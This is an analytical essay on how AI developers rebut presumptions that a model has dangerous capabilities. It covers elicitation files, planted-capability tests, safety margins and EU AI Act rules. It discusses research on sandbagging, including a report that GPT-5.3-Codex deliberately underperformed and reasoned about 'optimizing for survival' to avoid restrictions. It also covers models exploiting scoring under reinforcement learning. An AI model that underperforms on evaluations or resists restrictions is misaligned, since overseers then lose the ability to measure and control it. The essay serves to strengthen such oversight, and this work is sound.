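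Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. One could argue that the new controls were the required safeguards, or that the requirement applies only when a model has actually reached Critical. The framework's table of thresholds does not specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching a threshold, which left the decision to OpenAI.

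It is hard to say exactly how much the presumption slowed OpenAI's work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, both because of Astra and because of the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. The extra monitoring of Astra is easier to attribute to the presumption. From 7 August OpenAI monitored all use of the model with tools, and it estimated that its monitoring generally adds roughly 20% to the computing power being monitored. Many projects that used Astra were still waiting for more secure systems on 18 August. The company had slowed down, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

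On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led to this decision. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

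The presumption was useful here because it put stricter controls in place 25 days before OpenAI announced its finding, and the company used that time to look for the missing evidence. If OpenAI had treated Astra as below Critical until proven otherwise, it could have kept the old controls until September. The designation had further drawbacks for users. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

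### What OpenAI's written rule commits it to

OpenAI describes this practice in general terms in section 2.3 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including those in California and the European Union. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It adds that it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

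OpenAI presents this as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution", not as a binding rule. The decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so OpenAI could decide the other way next time without breaking the framework.

The section is also unclear about what would rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If a score is only a lower bound, a low score cannot rule this out by itself, yet OpenAI says that some evaluations can help do so. The word "one-time" may reconcile these statements, because a single round of testing gives a lower bound, while repeated work with different methods, expert red-teaming and outside tests could justify more confidence. OpenAI lists these sources of evidence but does not say how much of each it needs.

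In practice, OpenAI has accepted much less than proof. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card states that OpenAI could rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it equates with the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI relied on two sets of tests, one with just 20 problems. It placed ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity because the results were similar to o3's, while warning that better elicitation could raise them substantially.

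If OpenAI needed certainty to rule out a threshold, it would have had to treat both models as High in these fields, and probably as Critical too. It must be using a weaker standard, perhaps that it has no good reason to think the model is close to the threshold. That would be sensible, but OpenAI hasn't written its standard down, so nobody can hold the company to it.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

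Anthropic has changed its policy since it released Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* cited in its ASL-3 report allowed lighter safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. A newer version presents capability thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. In February 2026, Anthropic also withdrew an earlier pledge to pause development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The company argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals raced ahead. Even if that is true, a presumption has little force if a developer that fails to rebut it can continue anyway.

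Outsiders now have more influence over how Anthropic judges the evidence. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

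The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests lower than the critical capability level. A model that reaches the alert threshold prompts a closer assessment and a response plan. The gap leaves some room for under-elicitation, which a trigger at the critical level would not, but evaluators still have to elicit enough of the capability to reach the alert threshold.

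### A trigger that does not need a capability test

The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by using the amount of computation that went into training. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for large language models is

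training computation = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numerical weights) would therefore cross the line after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Neither poor testing by the developer nor sandbagging by the model can lower this figure.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. To rebut the presumption, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the classification stands. The provider therefore bears the burden of persuading the Commission.

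For models below the threshold, the Commission bears the burden of proof. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, but it must base the decision on criteria such as the model's size, capabilities and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The burden can therefore fall on different parties for two equally capable models because one took slightly more computation to train.

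Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. A more efficient developer may reach the same capability with less computation, and the measure excludes the computing time users use on each task, which can add a great deal of capability. The presumption also concerns systemic risk in general rather than any one dangerous ability. It brings duties to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice calls for a safety margin. The presumption is therefore better suited to deciding which models need serious testing than to deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold.

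### How presumptions fail

A presumption triggered by test scores may not apply when it should if a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, or else using a conservative upper bound on what the model would score if it tried, but nobody knows how to calculate such a bound. A safer rule would apply the presumption whenever there is evidence of sandbagging in a field, whatever the score.

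Vague standards of rebuttal cause problems even when the trigger works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that model's safeguards, similarly complains that OpenAI's High standard for security is so weak or vague that outsiders could hardly show that the company had failed to meet it.

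OpenAI has written a much clearer presumption for a different purpose. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary during research. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule has a trigger, a consequence, a standard of proof, a judge and a deadline. A rule for a capability threshold could specify all of these too, though its deadline would need to be weeks instead of minutes.

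Without a deadline, a presumption tends to become permanent. OpenAI repeated its precautionary wording about biology for gpt-5-thinking in August 2025, and it was still treating new models as High in biology when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That treatment may well be right, since later models are usually more capable. But the developer has little reason to look for evidence that would rebut the presumption. Suppose the safeguards will cost the developer 10 units over the rest of a model's life, and a thorough investigation costs 4 and has a 30% chance of showing that they can be lifted. The investigation would save 3 units on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer would rather keep the safeguards. If the model really is harmless, much of the harm from that choice falls on its users, and nobody learns how far the model was from the threshold.

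OpenAI has to meet the standard in its Preparedness Framework, but it also chooses the tests, assesses the results and decides when the standard changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Astra's status was still open. OpenAI has good reasons to update a document that dates largely from 2023, and it says it wants a broader approach to safety. A regulator could still limit the company's discretion by judging each model under the version of the rule in force when the presumption was triggered, unless the new version is stricter.

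## Judging evidence that a capability was seriously looked for

A harmless model and a badly tested dangerous one can get the same low score. A developer that wants to rebut a presumption of danger therefore has to show how its evaluators looked for the capability, and the assessor has to judge the search as well as the result. Suppose the developer of the model that scored 40% on the cyber-attack exercises, below the 50% threshold, submits a file describing its evaluators' search.

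### What the file should contain

An outsider should be able to work out from the file what the evaluators could have found and what they would have missed.

| Part of the file | What it should record | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skills, money, time and access of the attacker the evaluators imitated | Weaker than the attacker the threshold specifies |
| Methods | Every prompt, tool and scaffold tried, including those that did not help | Only the final set-up appears |
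| Token budgets | Scores at several budgets, with error bars | One budget, or a curve still rising at the cap |
| Task-specific training | The examples used, the amount of training, and scores before and after | None, although the attacker could do it |
| Failed attempts | How many failures people read, how they chose them and what they found | Only an average score |
| Stopping | The rule for ending the search, and when the evaluators set it | The search ended at the release date |

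The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist for the institute's own researchers that includes several of these items. The researchers establish a baseline, run a small pilot study, and report which methods helped and which did not. The institute reports failed methods partly to stop its teams from repeating each other's work. An outside assessor also needs those reports, to tell a method that achieved nothing from one that nobody tried.

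The checklist also covers elicitation techniques, such as fixing obvious faults, giving the model suitable tools and trying the known prompting methods. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. But the institute treats some of the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so two competent teams could follow the checklist and get different scores.

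*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on records. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to record what they changed, why they changed it and how the score moved, and to keep the full logs. It also advises them to compare early results with published scores, because a company that hosts a model may run a compressed or misconfigured copy that performs worse.

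The network also recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This prevents evaluators from fitting their prompts to the answers, but it can leave very few tasks for the decision. If the developer had only 100 exercises, the reported 40% might come from 25 of them. The standard uncertainty would then be about 10 points, as large as the distance to the threshold. A developer with so few tasks would do better to write more of them.

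An average score also does not show why the model failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate cannot show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks. For this reason, the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* recommends reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, as well as checking pass rates. They may show that the model misunderstood the instructions, gave its answer in the wrong format or declined the task without saying so.

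Reading a fairly small number of a model's failures can help show whether faults substantially lowered its score. Suppose the model failed 60 of 100 exercises but would have passed ten of those if a fault had not interfered. Its score would then have been 50% rather than 40%. If people read 17 failures chosen at random and find no such fault, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in six failures, or fewer than ten of the 60, has one. However, this covers only faults that a reader can recognise, and deliberate underperformance may look like an ordinary mistake.

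The reason for stopping matters because the developer controls when the search ends. If the last three methods added 6, 5 and 4 points and the evaluators ran out of time, a few more methods might well have taken the score over the threshold. The evidence is more convincing if the last five methods added nothing. The evaluators should set a stopping rule before they start, such as stopping after five different methods in a row have each added less than one point. Otherwise the developer could stop when the score gets close to the 50% threshold.

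None of these guides specifies how much searching is enough. METR (2024) suggested an early minimum that included basic training in following instructions and using tools, command-line access, and a scaffold that could manage long tasks. It called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Two years later, the International Network still considers it an open question which steps an evaluator with limited resources should prioritize.

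### Matching the attacker's effort

One way to decide whether evaluators searched hard enough for a capability is to ask what the relevant attacker could do. Nobody can show that a score is the best any user could ever get, because nobody can list all the people and methods that claim covers. To show that the evaluators did at least as well as a particular attacker could, the developer only needs to compare the two groups' labour, skill and access.

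The developer can also give its evaluators advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest letting evaluators train the model and use versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators who face fewer obstacles can reach the same result with less work. This advantage disappears if attackers obtain the weights.

The comparison must cover all attackers of the relevant kind together. If the red team has a 3% chance of finding a method that takes the model over the threshold, and each of 50 attackers independently has the same chance, there is a 78% chance that at least one attacker succeeds. Redwood Research therefore compares its hundred contractors with the whole pool of lone terrorists. Attackers who share methods are not independent, but they all benefit from one discovery.

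The European Union includes the standard of matching the attacker in a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". At a minimum, developers must match the relevant attackers' elicitation abilities, and the tools and software that the developers expect people to use with the model. Evaluators must have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score.

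The chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In that time, ten evaluators would put in 200 person-days, less than one full-time attacker could in a year. The evaluators may be far more skilled than the attacker and have better access, but the developer would have to show that. Using "state-of-the-art" methods is not enough either, since the best methods in the field may still be poor. The requirement to match the attacker is the more useful part of the clause because an assessor can compare the evaluation with a description of the attacker.

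Matching the red team to an attacker does not help when the danger is that the model will act on its own, because there is no attacker. Evaluators then have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart think it is currently unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done so.

### Redwood Research's argument about training

Redwood Research describes how a developer might try to argue that if the model had been underperforming, the evaluators' training would have stopped it. The developer would list the ways the model might underperform, show that training acts against each one, and show that it removes them.

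Redwood's list of ways a model can underperform includes sandbagging, a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, and imitation of human methods where other methods would work better. Such a list may be incomplete, and no test can show that it is complete. An evaluator who leaves out a form of underperformance will not think to train against it.

To show that training counters the items on the list, evaluators usually start from a helpful-only model, a version its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. If a model tends to avoid harmful tasks in general, including some in this training will probably correct this. But a model might hold back only on a few especially important tasks, which general training may not include. In that case, evaluators have to train it on the dangerous task itself, with separate examples for training and testing.

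Training a model on some dangerous tasks and testing it on the rest can miss a hidden capability by chance when there are few tasks. Suppose the evaluators have ten tasks and pick five at random for training. If the model holds back on one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task ends up in the test set, where the training may not stop the model from holding back. If it doesn't, the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task.

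A developer can instead argue that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can come up with the strategy, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones. At the time, Redwood thought models could barely do the reasoning that sandbagging requires. Apollo Research has since found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, which makes this argument much weaker.

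Checking scores against trends and task difficulty is still useful. A model that holds back on a few tasks produces an odd pattern of scores, and holding back on many gives ordinary training more chances to correct this. But these checks depend on knowing what a normal score would be, and nobody knows that for some abilities, such as deceiving the software that monitors a model's internal activity.

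Finally, the developer must show that the training removes underperformance, which requires people who can recognise or demonstrate good work. Redwood points out that a person can spend a week preparing an example of something a model does in five minutes, so the method need not fail as soon as models become more capable than their evaluators. But a model can learn the wrong approach from human examples. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts, so a model trained to copy the humans might do worse.

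Even with good examples, training may fail to correct underperformance because the training is too brief or the underperformance is too rare. A model that holds back on one task in a hundred loses at most one percentage point from its average score, so correcting it hardly improves the training result. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores of its own attempts and cannot learn from a strategy it never tries. Redwood thinks people could often solve this problem by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it.

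These doubts accumulate. If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the three steps and the doubts are independent, the whole argument holds with a probability of 73%. If the model could be above the threshold whenever the argument fails, the highest reasonable probability of danger is 27%. To bring this below 11%, the level at which light safeguards become acceptable, the assessor would have to be about 96% sure of each step.

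### Declaring the assumptions

An assessor can examine such an argument only if the developer writes it down. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require this. Developers would publish a list of the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the list was missing or the experts found it inadequate, the developer would have to stop development.

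The claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability rests on three main assumptions. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, their test tasks must be a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and they must have elicited the model's abilities adequately. The test tasks are a good measure only if a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous tasks some other way. For example, a model that cannot write an attack program from scratch might still assemble one from published parts.

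Claims about future models need seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs appear early enough for evaluators to notice them before the dangerous ability develops. Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions they list cannot currently be justified well, particularly those about future models and models that act on their own.

Read strictly, the proposal would therefore halt much of the work on advanced models, which its authors accept. A regulator who does not accept this could require heavy safeguards instead of a halt when a justification is inadequate. In either version, the list of assumptions shows the assessor what a pass depends on. If one assumption is that nobody outside the company can train the model, the developer cannot rely on the same file after publishing the weights.

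### Planted-capability tests

Evaluators can test some of these assumptions by experiment. In a planted-capability test, they hide an ability in a model themselves, so they know how much is hidden and can measure how much of it each method recovers.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They tried to bring the ability out without the password, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Models trained on poor demonstrations stayed below their real level however many they saw.

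These results were encouraging, but Greenblatt and colleagues studied only one source of the elicitation gap. Their method does not estimate what a model could gain from better tools, a better scaffold or a very large training run. A developer could recover every planted ability and still miss a gap as large as the one Project Naptime found with its new scaffold.

Evaluators also did much worse when they did not know which models had hidden capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team designed five models to be hard to classify. Two underperformed on some of the tests, and three were harmless. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

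The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average. The study is too small to give a reliable detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but it is a reason to be wary of accepting a file in which experts say they looked for sandbagging and saw none.

Training worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The researchers found this for one of the models only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to set up the training. The same technique improved some harmless models, one of them by 10 points, so a gain did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

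These false alarms matter less for a pass/fail rule than they did in the game, because the assessor wants to know what the relevant attacker could get the model to do. If that attacker could carry out the same training, the higher score counts whether or not the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging.

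A more recent technique works about as well as fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) adjusted a feature of the models' internal activity to match an honest reference. Across eleven models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance. The adjustment had little effect until it was nearly at full strength, so an evaluator who tried a weaker one and saw no improvement could easily have concluded that the models had no hidden capability.

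*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines training in which the supervisors are less capable than the model. Training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden performance in mathematics, science and programming. According to the summary published by MATS, a research fellowship programme, neither method was reliable alone. With only reinforcement learning, the models almost always learned to exploit the scoring instead of doing better work. The combination fails if a model can tell training from deployment, because it can then perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards.

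### What 18 recoveries out of 20 would show

Suppose the developer's file reports a planted-capability test in which its evaluators recovered 18 of 20 hidden abilities. The observed rate is 90%, but some of that could be luck. A method that recovers 72% of such abilities would recover at least 18 of 20 about 5% of the time. The 95% lower bound is therefore about 72%, so the method might miss as many as 28% of abilities like these.

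This is too many for the regret rule in the earlier example, where relying on the test stopped being better than giving every model heavy safeguards once the miss rate reached 12.5%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 12.5%, the evaluators would have to recover all of 23 planted abilities, or 47 out of 49.

The bound also applies only to abilities that resemble the planted ones. If half of all natural gaps resemble them and the method finds none of the rest, the lower bound for natural gaps falls from 72% to 36%. Nobody knows the true share. Le and colleagues found that the internal feature they adjusted differed between models that had learned to sandbag through prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so evaluators who had practised on one of these might miss the others.

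Taylor and colleagues saw a similar difference when they added random noise to the models' weights, a technique that can disrupt sandbagging. Scores roughly doubled for models that had only been told to underperform. For models trained to underperform, the best score was on average only 9% above the starting score, compared with 4% on tasks where they were not sandbagging.

A high recovery rate can also mean that the planted ability was easy to find. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, training restored performance by making the models worse at following their standing instructions, which included the order to underperform, rather than by making them averse to sandbagging. The researchers also had trouble training models that could withstand even weak elicitation. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb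 during safety evaluations* cautions that the behaviour planted in the weak-supervision study may be more superficial than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. The study's tasks were also short, and a long project offers many more opportunities for subtle sabotage.

Researchers are trying to build harder tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses models that withhold the hardest-to-find flaws when reviewing code. It assumes that evaluators already suspect the model, and it focuses on safety work, where a human or a weaker model reviews the answers. A developer could not simply apply a recovery rate from that setting to a dangerous-capability test with known answers.

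Redwood Research also points out that evaluators can hide only abilities that someone already knows how to elicit, so they cannot test whether their methods would recover a skill that nobody has managed to elicit. Redwood still thinks that success with several different kinds of planted underperformance would be fairly strong evidence, especially when there is also a good explanation of why the method works.

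Drug researchers face a similar problem when they compare a new drug with an established one and find no difference. Both drugs may have worked, but even a useless new drug would have produced this result if the patients did not take their pills or would have recovered anyway. ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups in clinical trials, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Researchers can demonstrate it by giving a third group a placebo and showing that the established drug beats it.

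A planted ability can serve the same purpose in a capability test. The evaluators should look for it in the same campaign, with the same tools and time limits, and without knowing which model contains it. If they miss it, their failure to find a dangerous ability in the new model means little. If they find it, they have shown that the campaign could detect at least one kind of hidden ability. A drug trial has the advantage that the established drug treats the same disease, whereas a planted ability may be hidden for different reasons than a natural one.

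### What developers have disclosed

Most developers' published policies would be of little help to an assessor. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every risk analysis and evaluation criterion would still have scored only 39% in that category.

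These scores cover far more than elicitation, and they measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. According to the study, low scores may also be natural in such a young field. More relevant here, the study found that companies often use phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Under a California law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason not to specify exactly how hard they will test.

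Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, has criticised the test reports on models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, mainly because the companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional hacking challenges, but did not say what score would have shown a dangerous capability.

He also gives examples of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times as large as the improvement Anthropic reported between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it gave the model several attempts.

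Stein-Perlman admits that he chose striking examples because the public information does not allow a systematic analysis, so his examples do not show that most tests are this poor. But the RE-Bench comparison is hard to dismiss. An assessor who had only Anthropic's report would not have known that a much higher score was possible.

### How a thick file can mislead

Developers can easily document hours and money, but neither shows that the search was good. The blue team's 160 person-hours in the sandbagging game produced one correct answer, while the technique that worked needed a single demonstration. Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost less with the better harness than with the standard one. An assessor should therefore ask whether each method has worked elsewhere, either by revealing a planted ability or by raising another model's score, and give little weight to methods that have not.

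A developer can also choose methods that are unlikely to work. Taylor and colleagues tried training their models not to refuse requests, but this did not recover either sandbagging model's hidden performance. Training on other tasks helped with the model that underperformed broadly but not with the one that underperformed selectively. With a model like the second, a developer could use both methods and truthfully report that fine-tuning had not raised the score. Unless the file specified the kind of training, an assessor might not notice that nobody had trained the model on the test itself.

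This need not be deliberate. Training on tool-based tasks takes more work to set up, which is why the blue team never got to it, and a company with a launch date has the same reason to put it off. The assessor does not have to decide whether the developer was dishonest or just busy, because the evidence has the same gap either way.

Missing tests are harder to spot than weak ones. Suppose a developer runs five tests, finds that the model exceeds the threshold on one, decides that this test was badly designed and reports only the other four. The developer might be right, but nobody outside the company could check. The International Network regards it as best practice to preregister tests, which means that researchers agree on their approach before they collect data. If the regulator held a copy of the plan, the developer would have to explain why it left out the fifth test.

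Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can do without independent evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as an existing model that counts as safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the existing one on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Poor elicitation could lower the new model's scores and so help it qualify, and the independent evaluators, who are most likely to notice the mistake, would then not be involved.

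### Drawing conclusions from an omission

Courts sometimes allow an adverse inference, the assumption that evidence a party failed to produce would have counted against it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel in a setting and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not return them. The court told the jury to value the jewel as one of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it and showed that it was not.

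An assessor can reason similarly about a missing test. Suppose the assessor puts the probability that the model is above the threshold at 5%, then notices that the file has no results from task-specific training. If developers leave these results out 60% of the time when the model is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is harmless, the omission is three times as likely for a dangerous model, and the probability rises to about 14%. This is enough to make heavy safeguards the better choice, although the developer has disclosed nothing bad.

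These rates are invented, and an assessor would rarely know the real ones. A developer may have innocent reasons for leaving something out, such as the cost of a test or the danger of publishing its details. The inference becomes stronger when the rule lists the required results in advance and lets developers submit sensitive ones in confidence, because that leaves fewer innocent reasons for an omission. The inference should not apply to evidence that nobody could reasonably have obtained.

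Existing proposals differ in how severely they treat an omission. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer did not justify its assumptions. The European Commission's chapter is much more lenient about missing outside evaluations. A developer that searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any may continue without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not specify how much uncertainty to add, so the developer could decide it is negligible.

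A rule-writer could make the consequence more definite by setting an assumed gain for each required result, to be applied if that result is missing. In the jewel case, the jury could assume only a stone that fit the setting. For a missing test, the limit could be the largest gain that the same step has produced in comparable models. If the developer left out the run with a larger token budget, and comparable models had gained up to 12 points from such a run, the assessor would treat the score of 40% as 52%. The model would fail, but the developer could run the test and replace the assumed 12 points with the real figure.

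## Setting a safety margin without a known error

Even after a developer has run every required test, part of the elicitation gap remains, because no list of tests can include methods that nobody has invented. A safety margin can allow for this remaining gap. Unlike a guard band, the margin can't be based on a known error, so its size has to be a convention. The rule-writer picks a gap size, and the rule protects only against gaps up to that size.

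### What a margin can promise

Suppose the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours on cyber-attack tasks. The simplest margin multiplies the score:

pass if demonstrated capability × margin factor < capability threshold

With a factor of 10, a model passes if it scores below 4 hours. The pass is correct if the best elicitation available to a relevant attacker would raise the score no more than tenfold, but nobody knows how likely that is. Similarly, an engineer who builds a five-metre sea wall on a coast without flood records knows that it will stop floods up to five metres, but not how often higher ones will come.

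Such a promise is still useful because people can argue about it. Someone who thinks the margin is too small has to claim that a gap of more than tenfold is realistic, and can cite cases such as GPT-4 Turbo, whose score rose about fourteenfold, from 5% to 71%, with Project Naptime's scaffold. Someone who thinks the margin is too large can point to harmless models that fail because they score between 4 and 40 hours. The rule-writer has to balance these two mistakes without the probabilities a metrologist would have.

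### Provisions without a number

The European Union's voluntary code for developers names under-elicitation as one reason for a safety margin. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, safeguards that users get around, and limits of the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

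The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Before release, the developer must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The reference to past accuracy may be the most useful part, because a developer whose last three models all proved more capable than its tests had indicated would struggle to defend a small margin for the fourth.

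CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk under the code but must define the tiers in advance, so they cannot easily loosen them just before a release. The margin seems less well protected, because the developer gives its details in each model's report, which it completes after testing, and Measure 4.1 does not expressly require a size beforehand. A developer with a tier at 50% could see a score of 40% and then decide that 8 points is an appropriate margin. Outsiders might never learn of this, because developers have to publish only summaries and, CSET notes, only under limited conditions.

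A margin can also be too small if it has to cover several uncertainties at once. Suppose a developer keeps 10 points in reserve and expects a gain of up to 6 points from improvements after release and an error of up to 6 points from under-elicitation. The margin covers either amount but not the combined 12 points. A rule should therefore state how much of the margin is for each purpose.

An early version of SB 1047, a California bill introduced in February 2024, exempted developers from most of its duties if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that their model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. They had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for modifications after training. This put the burden of proof on the developer, and the allowance for modifications covered a good part of the elicitation gap. But the bill did not specify what margin was reasonable,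 so a court might have had to decide, probably after something had gone wrong. Later amendments removed the exemption, although the final bill still required developers to assess the risks of post-training modifications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions "appropriate safety margins", but its example is a presumption about models whose danger OpenAI cannot rule out, which does not specify how large the margin should be.

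### Ways to choose the size

A margin set as a multiple of the score works better for scores measured in hours than for percentages, since ten times 40% is 400%, which no model can score. A multiple also gives no margin to a model that scores zero, even if the model failed because a tool was broken. A rule that uses a multiple therefore needs a minimum. For example, it could replace a score of zero with the lowest score that the test can reliably distinguish from zero.

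Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, instead defined its margin in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger below the level of capability that worried it, aiming for a sixfold buffer, and planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model just missed triggering a test and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next one, a factor of only 1.5 would remain for everything else (6 ÷ 4). The buffer mattered because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

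Anthropic meant this buffer mainly to stop training from overshooting the threshold, but extra training computation can also serve as a rough measure of gains from elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation had the same effect as five to twenty times more training computation. A sixfold buffer covers only the bottom of that range, and it could shrink to 1.5 times before the next test, which is below the range entirely.

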